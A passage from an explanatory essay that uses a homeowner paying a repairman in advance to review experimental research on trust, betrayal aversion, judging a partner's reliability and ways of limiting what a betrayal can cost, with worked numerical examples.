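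On their index, where zero means no aversion to ambiguity, the students averaged 0.07 for the card, 0.01 for the snack and −0.05 for the trust game. Only the average for the card differed reliably from zero. The students were less averse to uncertainty about a partner's good faith than about a card, but the snack and the trust game did not differ significantly. They also responded less to differences in likelihood in the trust game, as if a partner's choice were always closer to an even chance than it was. Li and colleagues infer that people prefer a gamble to relying on a partner when good faith is likely, and the reverse when it is unlikely.

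These results are a serious problem for the 2004 method, but they are weaker evidence that betrayal doesn't hurt. The bets paid €15 for a correct guess, so a student who bet that her partner would be selfish won money when he was. Ann, by contrast, can never profit from Ben's dishonesty. Someone who bets on a partner's conduct may not feel what she would if she had handed him her own money.

Experimenters can also tell people the odds. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, let people keep $5 or give it to a partner who might return $10. Some learned that the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was 46%, just below the break-even point of 50%, and others that it was 80%. Participants also decided about a lottery. According to Li and colleagues, neither this experiment nor one by Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), which compared human partners with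 computers, produced evidence of betrayal aversion.

*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies in which the trust game and the lottery had the same payoffs and the same chances of winning. People took the risk more often in the trust game, the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts. The researchers attribute this to "principled trustfulness", meaning that many people trust a stranger despite their doubts because they would feel bad about treating him as a cheat.

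Principled trustfulness lowers the break-even probability, and betrayal aversion raises it. If turning Ben down would be as unpleasant for Ann as losing $20, she should pay him whenever he is more than 50% likely to keep faith, because at 50% the deal loses her $20 on average, which is as bad for her as refusing. The same person can have both feelings, and an experiment that compares a partner with a lottery measures only which is stronger. This may partly explain why the studies disagree, since someone who has to write down a minimum probability is prompted to think about the chance of betrayal, while someone who has to say yes or no to a particular partner may think more about insulting him.

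The best evidence for betrayal aversion comes from an experiment in which the truster always faced a human partner. In *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, Aimone and Houser (2012) kept the chance of a bad outcome the same but varied how the truster learned her result, so that she would find out whether her own partner had betrayed her in only one version. People were much less likely to trust if they had to find out. Neither ambiguity about strangers nor a reluctance to give up control easily explains this, because both were present either way. The method of asking for minimum probabilities also can't be the only source of betrayal aversion, since Aimone and Houser observed people's decisions to trust.

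If the pain of being cheated comes from knowing about it, how much Ann suffers depends on how Ben cheats her. She will notice if he takes the $100 and never comes back. She may never learn that he reused the old valve, in which case she gets a poorer repair but doesn't feel the indignation.

Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, tried to separate the pain of betrayal from the dislike of losing money. Their participants, students in China, made 200 decisions about a lottery and 200 about anonymous partners. Each time they could keep a stake of up to ¥1 or risk it. The chance of doubling it ranged from 10% to 90%, and otherwise they lost half. They took fewer risks with partners than in the lottery. On a nine-point happiness scale, they rated a loss to a partner lower than a loss to chance (3.1 against 3.8), but a success with a partner higher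 than a win in the lottery (8.3 against 7.8). Ann should therefore allow for some extra pleasure if Ben proves honest as well as extra pain if he doesn't.

Tang and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these choices and concluded that betrayal aversion discourages cooperation more than loss aversion does. eLife published their paper, *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, alongside critical reviews. One reviewer observed that the model's measure of betrayal aversion appeared to be zero for about half the participants. Another pointed out that a partner who cheated took half the participant's stake, while in the lottery nobody received it, so the measure could reflect envy or a sense of unfairness. Researchers designed the risky dictator game to control for this. Tang and colleagues had also invented the partners' odds, and six participants doubted that the partners were real.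 In their reply, they agreed to stop presenting the measure as one of betrayal alone. The simpler finding that people took fewer risks with partners than in the lottery at the same odds depends much less on the model.

A single comparison between a partner and a lottery changes several things at once. To separate them, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Trust*, compared an ordinary trust game with versions that each remove one or more possible influences: attitudes to risk, concern about how the money is divided, betrayal aversion, and beliefs about the partner. The usual alternative is to measure each trait in a separate task and adjust for it statistically, but if that task measures someone's caution badly, some of the caution can be mistaken for fear of betrayal. Removing an influence from the game itself avoids this problem.

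Taken together, the studies suggest that some people, in some situations, mind being betrayed more than losing the same amount by chance, particularly when they will learn what their partner did. They don't support the idea that everyone has this aversion to the same degree. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, individuals' betrayal aversion showed no significant relationship with their risk aversion, so someone who gambles happily may still hate to be let down.

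### Should Ann count betrayal as a cost?

If Ann is deciding about her own money and a betrayal would upset her, she should count that distress as a real loss, just like the $100. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that Ben will keep his word. If she counts only money, paying him gains her $12 on average. If his cheating would also cause her distress equivalent to losing another $80, paying him costs her $12 on average, and she is better off without the deal.

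She can't take the $80 from an experiment, but she can ask herself how much she would pay, if Ben had stolen the $100, for it to have been an accident instead. Someone who would be furious for an evening might say $10, which raises the break-even probability only to about 65%, while someone who would lie awake for weeks might say much more. People may be poor judges of how long their anger will last, so a large answer is worth reconsidering.

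If Ann dreads betrayal, she may count that dread twice, by raising the probability she requires and by lowering her estimate of Ben's honesty. The dread should affect only the first, her threshold, because it is no evidence about Ben. She should estimate q as if she were advising a stranger, and then compare it with her own threshold.

The discomfort of refusing is also real, but Ann should treat it with more caution because Ben can create it. A cheat has good reason to act hurt when a customer asks for references. If Ann would turn him down by letter but not in person, she would be paying $100 to avoid an awkward minute.

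A person's own distress at being cheated doesn't belong in the calculation when she is deciding with someone else's money. Suppose an employee pays suppliers in advance on Ann's terms, so that her company gains $60 if a supplier delivers and loses $100 if it doesn't. If each supplier has a 70% chance of delivering, the company can expect seven gains and three losses over ten payments, which leaves it $120 ahead. A manager who treats each loss as a blunder will teach the employee to count a reprimand as part of what she could lose, and to refuse deals that would make the company money on average.

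## Judging whether the partner will keep faith

Ann should pay Ben $100 in advance only if he is more than 62.5% likely to do the repair. To estimate that chance, she can start with the base rate, how often people in his position keep faith. She can then adjust it for Ben's own record and for anything about him that a cheat would find hard to fake. She may be tempted to skip the base rate and start with her impression of Ben.

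### How often strangers keep faith

The best-studied base rate comes from the investment game, where the experimenter triples whatever the truster sends. In the original 1995 experiment, 30 of the 32 trusters sent something. Croson and Buchan (1999) report in *Gender and Culture* that the average truster sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents.

Because the money triples, a truster breaks even when the partner returns a third of what he receives. For each percentage point above or below that, the truster gains or loses three cents per dollar sent. The 1995 partners returned 30%, or 90 cents per dollar. The table compares them with a second group from the same experiment, who had seen a summary of the first group's results, and with Croson and Buchan's students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States. It also includes two samples that the economist James Cox collected, one for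 *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox 2000) and one for *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox 2004).

| Participants | Average sent | Average returned | Returned per dollar sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, first group | $5.16 | $4.66 | $0.90 |
| 1995, second group | $5.36 | $6.46 | $1.21 |
| Cox, first sample | $6.00 | $7.17 | $1.20 |
| Cox, second sample | $5.97 | $4.94 | $0.83 |
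| Croson and Buchan (on a $10 scale) | $6.80 | $10.14 | $1.49 |

Croson and Buchan added a communication treatment and let partners give away their own starting money too, which may explain their high figure. Procedure affects returns in other trust experiments as well. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 versions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants and found that how much partners returned depended on the multiplier, on whether people played both roles and on whether they were students. Their earlier analysis of 84 versions, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 30% of the variation in returns to differences in procedure. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, cite a survey in which partners typically returned about a third of the tripled sum. A truster can expect to get back roughly what she sent, though the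 amount varies widely.

But few partners behave like the average. According to EconPort, 28 partners in the first 1995 group had a truster who sent more than $1. Twelve of them returned nothing or $1, twelve returned more than the truster had sent, and four fell in between. In Cox's second sample, 13 trusters sent all $10, and only five of them got at least $10 back.

Partners can produce an average return of one third in very different ways. If every partner returned a third, a truster could never lose. If two partners in three returned half and the other returned nothing, the average would be the same, but a truster would have a one in three chance of losing everything she sent. Ann's repair is all or nothing, so she needs to know what share of partners keep faith.

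In the all-or-nothing games that Bohnet and colleagues compared across six countries, between 28% and 46% of partners were fair. These rates are too low to justify paying $100 in advance, but they all exceed the 25% that a $20 deposit requires. However, those partners were anonymous strangers whom nobody could punish, while Ann knows Ben's name and address. A better base rate for Ben would be the share of local repairmen who finish the job after customers pay in advance, even if Ann can only estimate it by asking ten neighbours.

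She should be especially careful if her estimate makes her want to risk everything. Ashraf and colleagues asked trusters in Russia, South Africa and the United States how much they expected back. For most amounts sent, the average guess was close to what partners returned. The clear exception was people who sent all 100 units, who expected about 150 back but got about 100. One likely reason is that people who overrate their partners are the most inclined to send everything.

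Dividing people into narrower groups doesn't always improve the estimate. Croson and Buchan found that women returned 37% of their money and men 29%. But *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found no significant difference between men's and women's trustworthiness in the trust game.

### Trust or generosity?

People hand over money both when they trust someone to return it and when they expect nothing back, so Ann can't be sure that her neighbours have good reason to trust Ben just because half the street pays him in advance. Cox used three games to separate these motives. The first was the ordinary investment game. In the second, the partner could not return anything, so nobody could send money hoping for a return. In the third, partners received the same sums as in the first game, but no truster had chosen to send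 them, so the partners had no favour to repay.

In Cox's second sample, people sent $5.97 on average when the partner could return money and $3.63 when the partner couldn't. On this measure, $3.63 of what they sent, about 61%, was generosity, and the other $2.34 reflected trust. Partners returned $4.94 in the ordinary game but gave $2.06 when nobody had trusted them, so they returned the additional $2.88 because they had been trusted.

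These proportions vary between samples. In Cox's first sample, people sent $6.00 when a return was possible and $5.81 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. People again sent less when the partner could return nothing, but partners did not give significantly less when nobody had chosen to trust them.

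Subtracting one game from another also assumes that trust adds to generosity. Ashraf and colleagues had the same people play both games, and 24 of their 179 trusters sent less when the partner could return money. A referee of Cox's paper had suggested that someone who would gladly give away $5 might send less if the partner could return money, because she would feel betrayed if he kept it all. If so, Cox's subtraction underestimates trust. Still, generosity clearly plays a part, since only 36% of the people who sent money in Ashraf and colleagues' experiment expected to profit.

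Ann can therefore learn little from the fact alone that her neighbours paid Ben in advance, and should ask them what happened next. The findings about partners are more useful to her. If much of good faith is ordinary generosity, the way Ben treats people who have no claim on him is evidence of how he will treat her. In a separate game, Ashraf and colleagues let people share a sum with a stranger or keep it. They estimate that someone who shared it equally would return about 15 percentage points more in the trust game than someone who kept it all, a large difference given that the average partner returned 27%. But these people chose anonymously, and Ben may be kinder when customers are watching.

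### The partner's record

Suppose Ann still thinks Ben equally likely to be a decent tradesman (a 90% chance of keeping faith) or a doubtful one (40%), which averages to 65%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the following results as she learns about his earlier jobs:

| What Ann learns | Chance that Ben is decent | Chance that he keeps faith next time |
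|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 65% |
| One honest job | 69% | 75% |
| Three honest jobs | 92% | 86% |
| One case of cheating | 14% | 47% |
| One case of cheating and two honest jobs | 46% | 63% |

If Ben cheats once, her estimate falls by 18 points, while one honest job raises it by only 10. Even doubtful tradesmen often do honest work, but decent ones rarely cheat, so cheating is stronger evidence. After cheating once, Ben needs two honest jobs to bring her estimate back above 62.5%.

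People respond to a partner's record. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants and measured how much the amount people sent to the same partner changed between the first and last rounds. The share of the money that the partner returned had by far the strongest influence. If one partner returned 10 percentage points more than another, people's trust in the partner who returned more rose by about 0.3 standard deviations more over the game. The participants' age, sex and continent had no significant effect, nor did the number of rounds.

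These results show how people react to a partner's record, not how well that record predicts what the partner will do. In many of the experiments, a computer program played the partner and returned money at a set rate, so past behavior was a reliable guide by design. When both players were real people, trusters sent less as the game went on than they did with programmed partners. Duncan and colleagues attribute this to the last few rounds, when players have few future exchanges to protect. A good record is also poor evidence about a partner who behaves well only until he is trusted.

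Hearing bad things about a partner beforehand can interfere with learning from how the partner behaves. In 13 of the studies, experimenters told some participants about the partner's character or trustworthiness before the game. When the information was unfavourable, the partner's conduct had only about a third of its usual effect. Favourable information didn't weaken the effect, and in eight other studies it made no significant difference whether the partner belonged to the participant's own group. So if a neighbour calls Ben a crook, Ann may go on underrating him through a series of honest jobs. She can guard against this by deciding in advance how much the remark should count, and then updating her estimate as in the table.

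How Ann gets Ben's record also matters. Even if Ben has cheated half of his last 20 customers, he can provide three glowing references. Three good reports would justify the 86% in the table if Ann picked the customers at random from a full list of his jobs, but she learns almost nothing from customers he picks. Even a full list misses any cheating that the customers never noticed, such as a reused valve. Ann also can't test Ben on a hundred trial repairs first, as she might test software.

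### Signs that a cheat can't afford

If Ben is new in town, Ann has to judge him by signs such as his van, his manner and his certificates. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, in *Trust in Signs* (2001), call this a second problem of trust. The truster wants to know whether the partner has the qualities that would make him keep faith, but she sees only signs of them, which a cheat has good reason to copy. They say a sign is informative only if it is harder for a cheat to show than for an honest partner. It is fully reliable if every honest partner can show it and no cheat can.

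An honest repairman and a cheat will each weigh the cost of a sign of trustworthiness against what he gains from being trusted. Ben earns $40 from Ann if he is honest and $100 if he cheats. If a $30 uniform would win her over, both kinds of repairman would buy it, but the honest one would come out $10 ahead and the cheat $70 ahead. A sign that costs everyone the same therefore attracts cheats more than honest partners if they can use it only once.

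A sign of honesty is more useful if it takes a long time to pay for itself. Suppose a workshop costs $2,000 to fit out. An honest repairman who makes $40 a job recovers the money after 50 jobs. A cheat who makes $100 a job needs 20 victims, and if word gets around after five, he has lost $1,500. The same workshop costs much more per customer for a repairman who can't keep his customers.

Most signs are only partly reliable. Ann can work out how much one should change her mind by comparing how common it is among honest partners and among cheats:

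```
                                     share of honest partners who show it
odds of honesty  =  earlier odds  x  ------------------------------------

share of cheats who show it
```

If she starts out thinking the repairman is as likely to be honest as not, and 80% of honest repairmen show the sign, then seeing it should raise her estimate that he is honest above 62.5% only if fewer than 48% of cheats show it too.

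By this standard, a person's manner is very weak evidence. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled studies in which people judged whether someone was lying without special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements, but also 53% of lies. If Ann is as good a judge as these people, an honest-sounding promise from Ben should raise her estimate from 50% to less than 54%.

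Faces influence whom people trust even when better evidence is available. *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation* reports that people who care about others' payoffs kept placing more trust in partners with trustworthy-looking faces, whatever feedback they received. This suggests that first impressions are strong, but gives no reason to think they are accurate.

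### Cues that cheats supply

A cheat can give many of the cues people use to judge trustworthiness as easily as an honest partner can. Yip and Schweitzer (2015) review several in *Trust promotes unethical behavior*. Patients trusted doctors in white coats more than other doctors and were more willing to discuss sexual and psychological problems with them. At a train station, commuters were more likely to lend a stranger their phone if he first said he was sorry about the rain. People also become more trusting when they feel happy or grateful for reasons unrelated to the partner.

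Con artists supply such cues deliberately. In one fraud that Yip and Schweitzer describe, people in company uniforms drive a van with a matching logo into a busy car park and sell "extra" speakers at a discount, some of which don't work. Ann would make the same mistake if she trusted Ben because of the lettering on his van. She could catch it by asking how much the lettering would cost a cheat, and then calling the company on a number she found herself.

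Another trick is to make the victim prove his own trustworthiness, so that he is too busy earning his partner's approval to check the partner. Nigerian swindlers ran a background check on John Worley, an American psychotherapist, before letting him take part in their scheme. He later wired $80,000 abroad to people he had never met. If Ann has answered all of Ben's questions and he has answered none of hers, she should start her assessment of him again.

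A cheat can fake a track record too. Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm was a huge fraud, claimed steady returns of at least 10% a year. He was a member of the Jewish community and worked closely with well-known Jewish executives and foundations, whose reputations reassured other investors. To an outsider, each new client looked like another person who had examined the firm and approved of it, but many clients may have been relying on one another. Ann can check for this by asking each person who recommends a partner how they know he is reliable. If ten people all trace their confidence to the same source, she has only one independent recommendation, or none if that source is the partner himself.

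In the "grandparent scam", a caller claims to be a grandson arrested abroad who needs bail money, and he begs the grandparent not to tell his parents. A real grandson might be embarrassed enough to ask for this, but he would lose the help of the people most likely to get him out. A cheat needs secrecy because one call to the parents would expose him. The request is a sign of dishonesty under Bacharach and Gambetta's rule, because an honest caller loses more by making it than a cheat does.

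### Mistakes that refusing conceals

If Ann trusts too readily, she will find out from her losses. Suppose she believes that 80% of local repairmen are honest when only half are. She then loses an average of $20 per deal, but there is an 81% chance that at least two of the first five repairmen will cheat her. If she had been right, the chance would be only 26%.

The opposite mistake is much harder to discover, because nothing happens to correct it. If she believes that half of them are honest when the true figure is 80%, she turns them all down and misses an average gain of $28 each time.

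Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the effect of this one-sided feedback in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of other people and decided which of them to trust with money. On the whole, they underestimated how many were trustworthy. Some participants then learned how every person in the videos had behaved, while others learned only about the people they had trusted. Those who learned about everyone became less cynical than the others.

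Ashraf and colleagues' finding that trusters' guesses were mostly accurate, and sometimes too high, does not necessarily contradict this, because the comparison covers only amounts that people chose to send. It leaves out anyone who was too suspicious to send anything. The meta-analysis by Duncan and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Fetchenhauer and Dunning's result. In some of its experiments, people saw what the partner would have done even in rounds when they kept their money, but this had no significant effect on how much their trust changed. The estimate is imprecise, however, and people who meet the same partner many times have other chances to learn about him.

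Ann can find out whether she is too suspicious by writing down how likely she thinks each repairman is to do the work, including those she rejects, and later asking customers who hired them whether they did it. If she gave ten men a 50% chance each and eight of them did the work, her estimates are too low. Trying the rejected men with a $20 deposit would tell her less. Ben would make $40 by doing the repair and collecting the rest of the price, but only $20 by disappearing with the deposit, so even a cheat would do the work. She would find out whether he can fix a boiler, but to learn whether he is honest with $100, she has to ask people who paid him in full up front.

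## Limiting what a betrayal can cost

If Ann can't find out whether Ben can be trusted with $100, she can try to risk less. Every way of doing so has a drawback, such as a fee, a delay or a risk that moves to Ben. Some precautions may also offend him and make him less reliable. Some philosophers and economists argue that Ann can do better by letting Ben see how much she stands to lose.

### Splitting the payment

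Suppose Ann pays $50 before the repair and $50 after it. Her exposure halves, and her break-even probability falls from 62.5% to 45% (50/110). Ben's temptation falls further, from $60 to $10, because he now gets $50 by cheating and $40 by doing the work. But the repair costs him $60, so if Ann refuses to pay the second half, he loses $10. The table shows how these amounts change with the size of the first payment:

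| Paid before the work | Ann's exposure | Break-even probability | Ben's temptation | Ben's loss if Ann never pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 62.5% | $60 | None |
| $60 | $60 | 50% | $20 | None |
| $50 | $50 | 45% | $10 | $10 |
| $40 | $40 | 40% | None | $20 |
| $20 | $20 | 25% | None | $40 |

Ann can protect herself by holding back up to $40 without putting Ben at risk, because he still gets enough to cover his $60 in costs. Each additional dollar she holds back shifts a dollar of risk from her to him.

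If Ann holds back too much, Ben may doubt that she will pay the rest. He can keep the $20 deposit and leave, or do the repair and end up $40 ahead if she pays and $40 behind if she doesn't. If he cares only about money, he will do the work only if he thinks she is more than 75% likely to pay. A deposit that looks safe to Ann can therefore drive away a repairman who would have done the job for $50 in advance.

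Paying in more instalments helps only if unfinished work is worth something. A painter who leaves after three rooms out of four has still done useful work, but if Ben leaves three quarters of the way through, Ann has paid $75 for a boiler in pieces. For a job like that, she should hold back a large final payment until the boiler runs.

### Starting small

Ann could also give Ben a small job first and larger ones later. The economist Joel Watson analyses this approach in *Starting Small and Commitment*. In his model, two partners who are unsure of each other agree on how the stakes will change over time, and each decides at every point whether to cooperate or betray. The best arrangements generally start with small stakes and raise them gradually. Partners worth keeping can then cooperate, no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

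This works because the partners can make the first loss as small as they like, while the gains from a good partner continue. Suppose Ann thinks that only one repairman in ten is honest. If she risks $1 on each, she expects to lose about $9 before she finds an honest one, who can save her $60 on every later repair.

The cheats, however, must actually take the dollar. As a summary of a research project on Grantome, a database of grants, explains, the aim is to induce a partner who wouldn't gain from long-term cooperation to cheat early, while little is at stake. Whether he does depends on how quickly the stakes rise. Suppose Ann pays $10 in advance for a small job, on which Ben would earn $4 honestly, and her next job will be worth $30. He can cheat now for $10, or earn $4 now and cheat on the next job:

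```
cheat now       >  work now, cheat next time
   $10          >  $4 + (p x $30)
     p          <  20%
```

p is the chance that he will still be around and have Ann's business when the next job comes. A man leaving town this week will take the $10, while one who expects to stay will do the small job well and wait for the $30. If the next job is worth only $11, anyone with less than a 55% chance of getting it gains more by cheating now.

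Slower growth therefore exposes more cheats, but it takes longer. If Ann raises the stakes by 10% each time, she needs 25 further jobs to get from $10 to more than $100, and few people have that many repairs. Cheats reveal themselves quickly in Watson's model, but there both sides can betray, so a cheat who waits may be cheated first. Ben doesn't face that risk if Ann always pays in advance. Watson also finds that cheats reveal themselves more slowly under a strict condition on renegotiation. Ann should decide on the schedule beforehand and be wary if Ben presses her to skip steps after one good job.

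A small first job screens out people who are passing through, badly need cash today, or can't do the work. It doesn't screen out a patient cheat, or someone who would never steal $10 but might steal $5,000.

The biologists Roberts and Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, proposed a related strategy, raise-the-stakes, for partners who take turns helping each other. A player gives very little at first, then gives more if the partner matches it. Two neighbours might begin by lending each other a ladder and end by minding each other's children. *The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner and the experimenters doubled each gift. Participants gave more over successive rounds, whether their partner chose freely or was a stooge who always matched their gifts. They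 also tended to match rises and falls in what their partner gave. This shows that people build up cooperation in steps without being told to, but the stooge never cheated, so matching was always safe with him.

Starting small can also waste good opportunities. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared relationships where the truster could choose among several levels of trust with ones where the truster had to trust fully or not at all. In both their theory and their experiments, the gradual approach sometimes lowered the two players' combined earnings. One reason is that the partner may have been honest all along. If Ben was, each $10 job Ann gives him earns her $6 when she could have earned $60.

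### Hostages, escrow and reputation

Ben could instead leave something with Ann that he will lose if he cheats. Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), compared such arrangements between firms to the old practice of exchanging hostages. The best hostage is worth a lot to the person who gives it and little to the person who holds it, who then has little reason to keep it. Suppose Ben leaves his late father's tools, which he values at $80 and Ann could sell for $10. If he disappears with her $100, he gains only $20, compared with $40 for honest work. Leaving $80 in cash would have the same effect as Ann paying him only $20 in advance, and she would be tempted to keep it.

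A hostage mainly makes Ben less likely to cheat. It does little to reduce Ann's loss if he does, since she would still be $90 out of pocket. Offering one is also evidence that Ben is honest, because an honest repairman expects to get his tools back, while a cheat expects to lose them.

Suppose a third party charges Ann $5 to hold her $100 in escrow and pass it to Ben when the work is done. If Ben never turns up, she loses only the fee, so she breaks even on average when he is about 8% likely to do the repair. The fee is worth paying if it is less than the average loss it prevents, which is $100 times the chance that Ben cheats. Escrow is therefore the better choice unless she is at least 95% sure of him.

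But someone has to decide whether the work is done. If Ann decides alone, Ben has to trust her to be fair. If the escrow agent decides, the agent must be honest and know something about boilers, and even then would probably miss a reused valve. Ben also has to buy the parts with his own money.

Ben's reputation works like a hostage held by the whole neighbourhood. If a bad review drives away two future customers worth $40 each, he loses $80 by cheating to gain $60. Sonmez, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Cooperation*, describes a field experiment on how people respond to being seen. A utility company asked residents to let it restrict their air conditioners at peak hours to prevent blackouts. Residents were three times as likely to sign up when a public sheet showed their neighbours who had done so. They gave up little by signing up, however, and Ben would have no future customers to lose if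 he were about to retire or leave town.

Relying on reputation also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have none to put at risk. Sonmez argues that when people know little about someone's past, they judge him by his social status instead, so they may trust a native-born stranger more than a refugee with an equally good record. If Ann insists on a long list of reviews, she may turn away a partner whom a small deposit would have made safe enough. Reviews also give Ann power over Ben, because she can get free work from him by threatening to write an unfair one, just as he could get more money from her once her boiler was in pieces.

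### Promises that bind no one

Ann can also ask Ben to promise. If both cared only about money, his answer would be worthless, because words change neither his costs nor his payment. In *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren tested this with 264 students at the University of Minnesota. Each student played ten investment games, every time with a different anonymous partner in another building. In some games the pair could not communicate. In others each player could make a non-binding proposal of an amount to send and a share to return, and in still others they could first chat in writing for a minute, also without binding themselves to anything.

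Over the first five games, pairs who could chat reached an agreement 79% of the time, compared with 60% for pairs who could exchange only numbers. Trusters who could chat sent more than those who could not communicate, and their partners returned a larger share. When a pair had agreed in both words and numbers, the truster sent nearly everything. Exchanging only numbers had a much weaker effect, which vanished in the last five games. Pairs who exchanged numbers but failed to agree earned less together than pairs who had not communicated.

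Ben-Ner and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) in which only one player could send a message. Trust and good faith both increased when that player was the partner, but not when it was the truster. Charness and Dufwenberg think that people keep their promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone whose hopes they had raised. Ready-made promises seem to have less effect. In another study that Ben-Ner and colleagues describe, some partners could choose a ready-made promise to return at least as much as the truster had sent. Those who chose it did not return more on average, although fewer of them left the truster worse off.

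People can hardly tell lies from the truth, so a promise may not help Ann judge Ben, but it can still make him more reliable if he dislikes breaking his word. It has no effect on a practised cheat. Ann should ask Ben to say in his own words what he will do and by when, since she loses nothing by asking, but she shouldn't treat his answer as a substitute for a split payment. The Minnesota students risked at most $1 in each game, so the experiment doesn't show how well a promise holds up when $60 is at stake.

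### When protection makes partners worse

Precautions can backfire if the partner takes them as an insult. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, who could set a minimum beforehand. Most agents did less when the principal set one, and most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

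The principal's payoff did not simply rise or fall with the strictness of the minimum. A low minimum can be worse than either no minimum or a strict one, because it annoys willing workers and guarantees little work. In an invented example, five of ten workers would freely do 30 units of work each and the other five would do none, for a total of 150. A minimum of 5 units brings the idle workers up to 5 but annoys the willing ones, who drop to 15, and the total falls to 100. A minimum of 20 might annoy the willing workers even more, but everyone must do at least 20, so the total is at least 200.

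Later experiments suggest that this cost is real but usually smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium minimums four times with 476 participants. Some agents again did less under control, but usually not enough to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. Kajackaite and Werner (2015) had people do actual work and found that a minimum had no significant effect on average output, though it had some undesired effects on how performance changed over time. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, found little sign of hidden costs from explicit incentives among nearly 3,000 households. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that results also differ between countries and suggest that local institutions could explain this.

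Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their participants how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs. Their answers were as negative about control as those in the original study, even though they had reacted only mildly when money was at stake. In another experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs of control now outweighed the benefits. People apparently object to control more strongly when objecting costs them nothing. So if Ben grumbles about a split payment, that alone is weak evidence that he will do a worse job.

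Sonmez cites research suggesting that when an authority enforces cooperation, people come to think that others cooperate only to avoid punishment, and may be more likely to take advantage of others once the enforcement ends.

None of these experiments tested a split payment. A minimum tells a worker how much to do, while a split payment changes only when Ben gets his money and leaves him free to do the repair as he likes. Split payments are also common enough that he needn't take one personally. Ann has more reason to worry about precautions that single him out, such as standing over him while he works.

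### Trust that makes partners trustworthy

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), argues that trust can help create the good faith it depends on. Most people want others to think well of them. When Ann pays Ben in advance, she shows him that she thinks he is honest, and he will lose her good opinion if he cheats. This gives Ben a reason to keep his word even if he has no particular sense of duty. Ann has to take some risk for this to work, because if she were completely protected, paying in advance wouldn't show Ben what she thinks of him.

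The argument holds only if Ben cares what Ann thinks and believes that she chose to trust him. If his was the only number she could find, or if he thinks she is a fool, he has no reason to take her payment as a compliment. He must also value her good opinion more than the money, which is more plausible for $60 than for $6,000.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (2007), Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo tested whether being trusted makes people more trustworthy. They asked trusters how confident they were that their partners would honor their trust, and asked partners how confident they thought the trusters were. Partners who believed the truster was counting on them were more likely to honor that trust. This evidence is hard to interpret, because people who already intend to be honest may assume that others expect it of them.

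Bruni and Tufano (2017), in *The value of vulnerability*, changed what people knew about each other instead. They had 208 students in Milan play three games, each with a new partner. Both players started with five tokens, and the experimenters tripled whatever one gave to the other. After the first game, the researchers labelled each partner as fair or not, based on whether he had given at least as much as he got. In one version, later trusters saw this label, and the partners knew this. In the other, nobody saw it. A partner with a bad label who received a large transfer in the first version knew that the truster had knowingly taken a risk on him.

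For the third game, partners wrote down how much they would return for each amount the truster might send. Among the 56 who had not been fair in the first game, the estimated return on a transfer of all five tokens was 3.29 when the truster knew their record and 2.25 when she didn't. The information made no difference to partners who had been fair from the start.

The result supports Pettit only weakly. The difference is significant at the usual threshold only because Bruni and Tufano tested for it in one direction (p = 0.027, or about 0.054 if tested in both). It becomes clearer once they adjust for how generous each partner was in the second game. Another limitation is that partners said what they would do if someone trusted them, before they knew whether anyone had. In the second game, partners responded to actual transfers, but there were only 20 cases in which trusters sent four or five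 tokens to a previously unfair partner, too few for a test.

Earlier experiments had found no such effect. In one by Malhotra (2004), partners returned more when the truster had done more for them, but how much she had risked made no difference. Bruni and Tufano reply that his partners had no reason to think she took the risk because of their own record. Research that Sonmez reviews also suggests that a risk makes partners more trustworthy only if the truster chose to take it. In one experiment, partners became more trustworthy when the truster had picked a game in which they could hurt her. In another, where the rules let partners take the truster's own money, trusters sent less.

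### Choosing between protection and visible trust

Ann can put the choice in numbers. If she pays $100 in advance, her average gain is $160 × q − $100, where q is the chance that Ben keeps faith. If she splits the payment equally, it is $110 × q − $50. Paying in full is better only if the trust it shows makes Ben sufficiently more reliable:

| Chance of good faith with a split payment | Chance needed to justify paying in full |
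|---|---|
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 93% |

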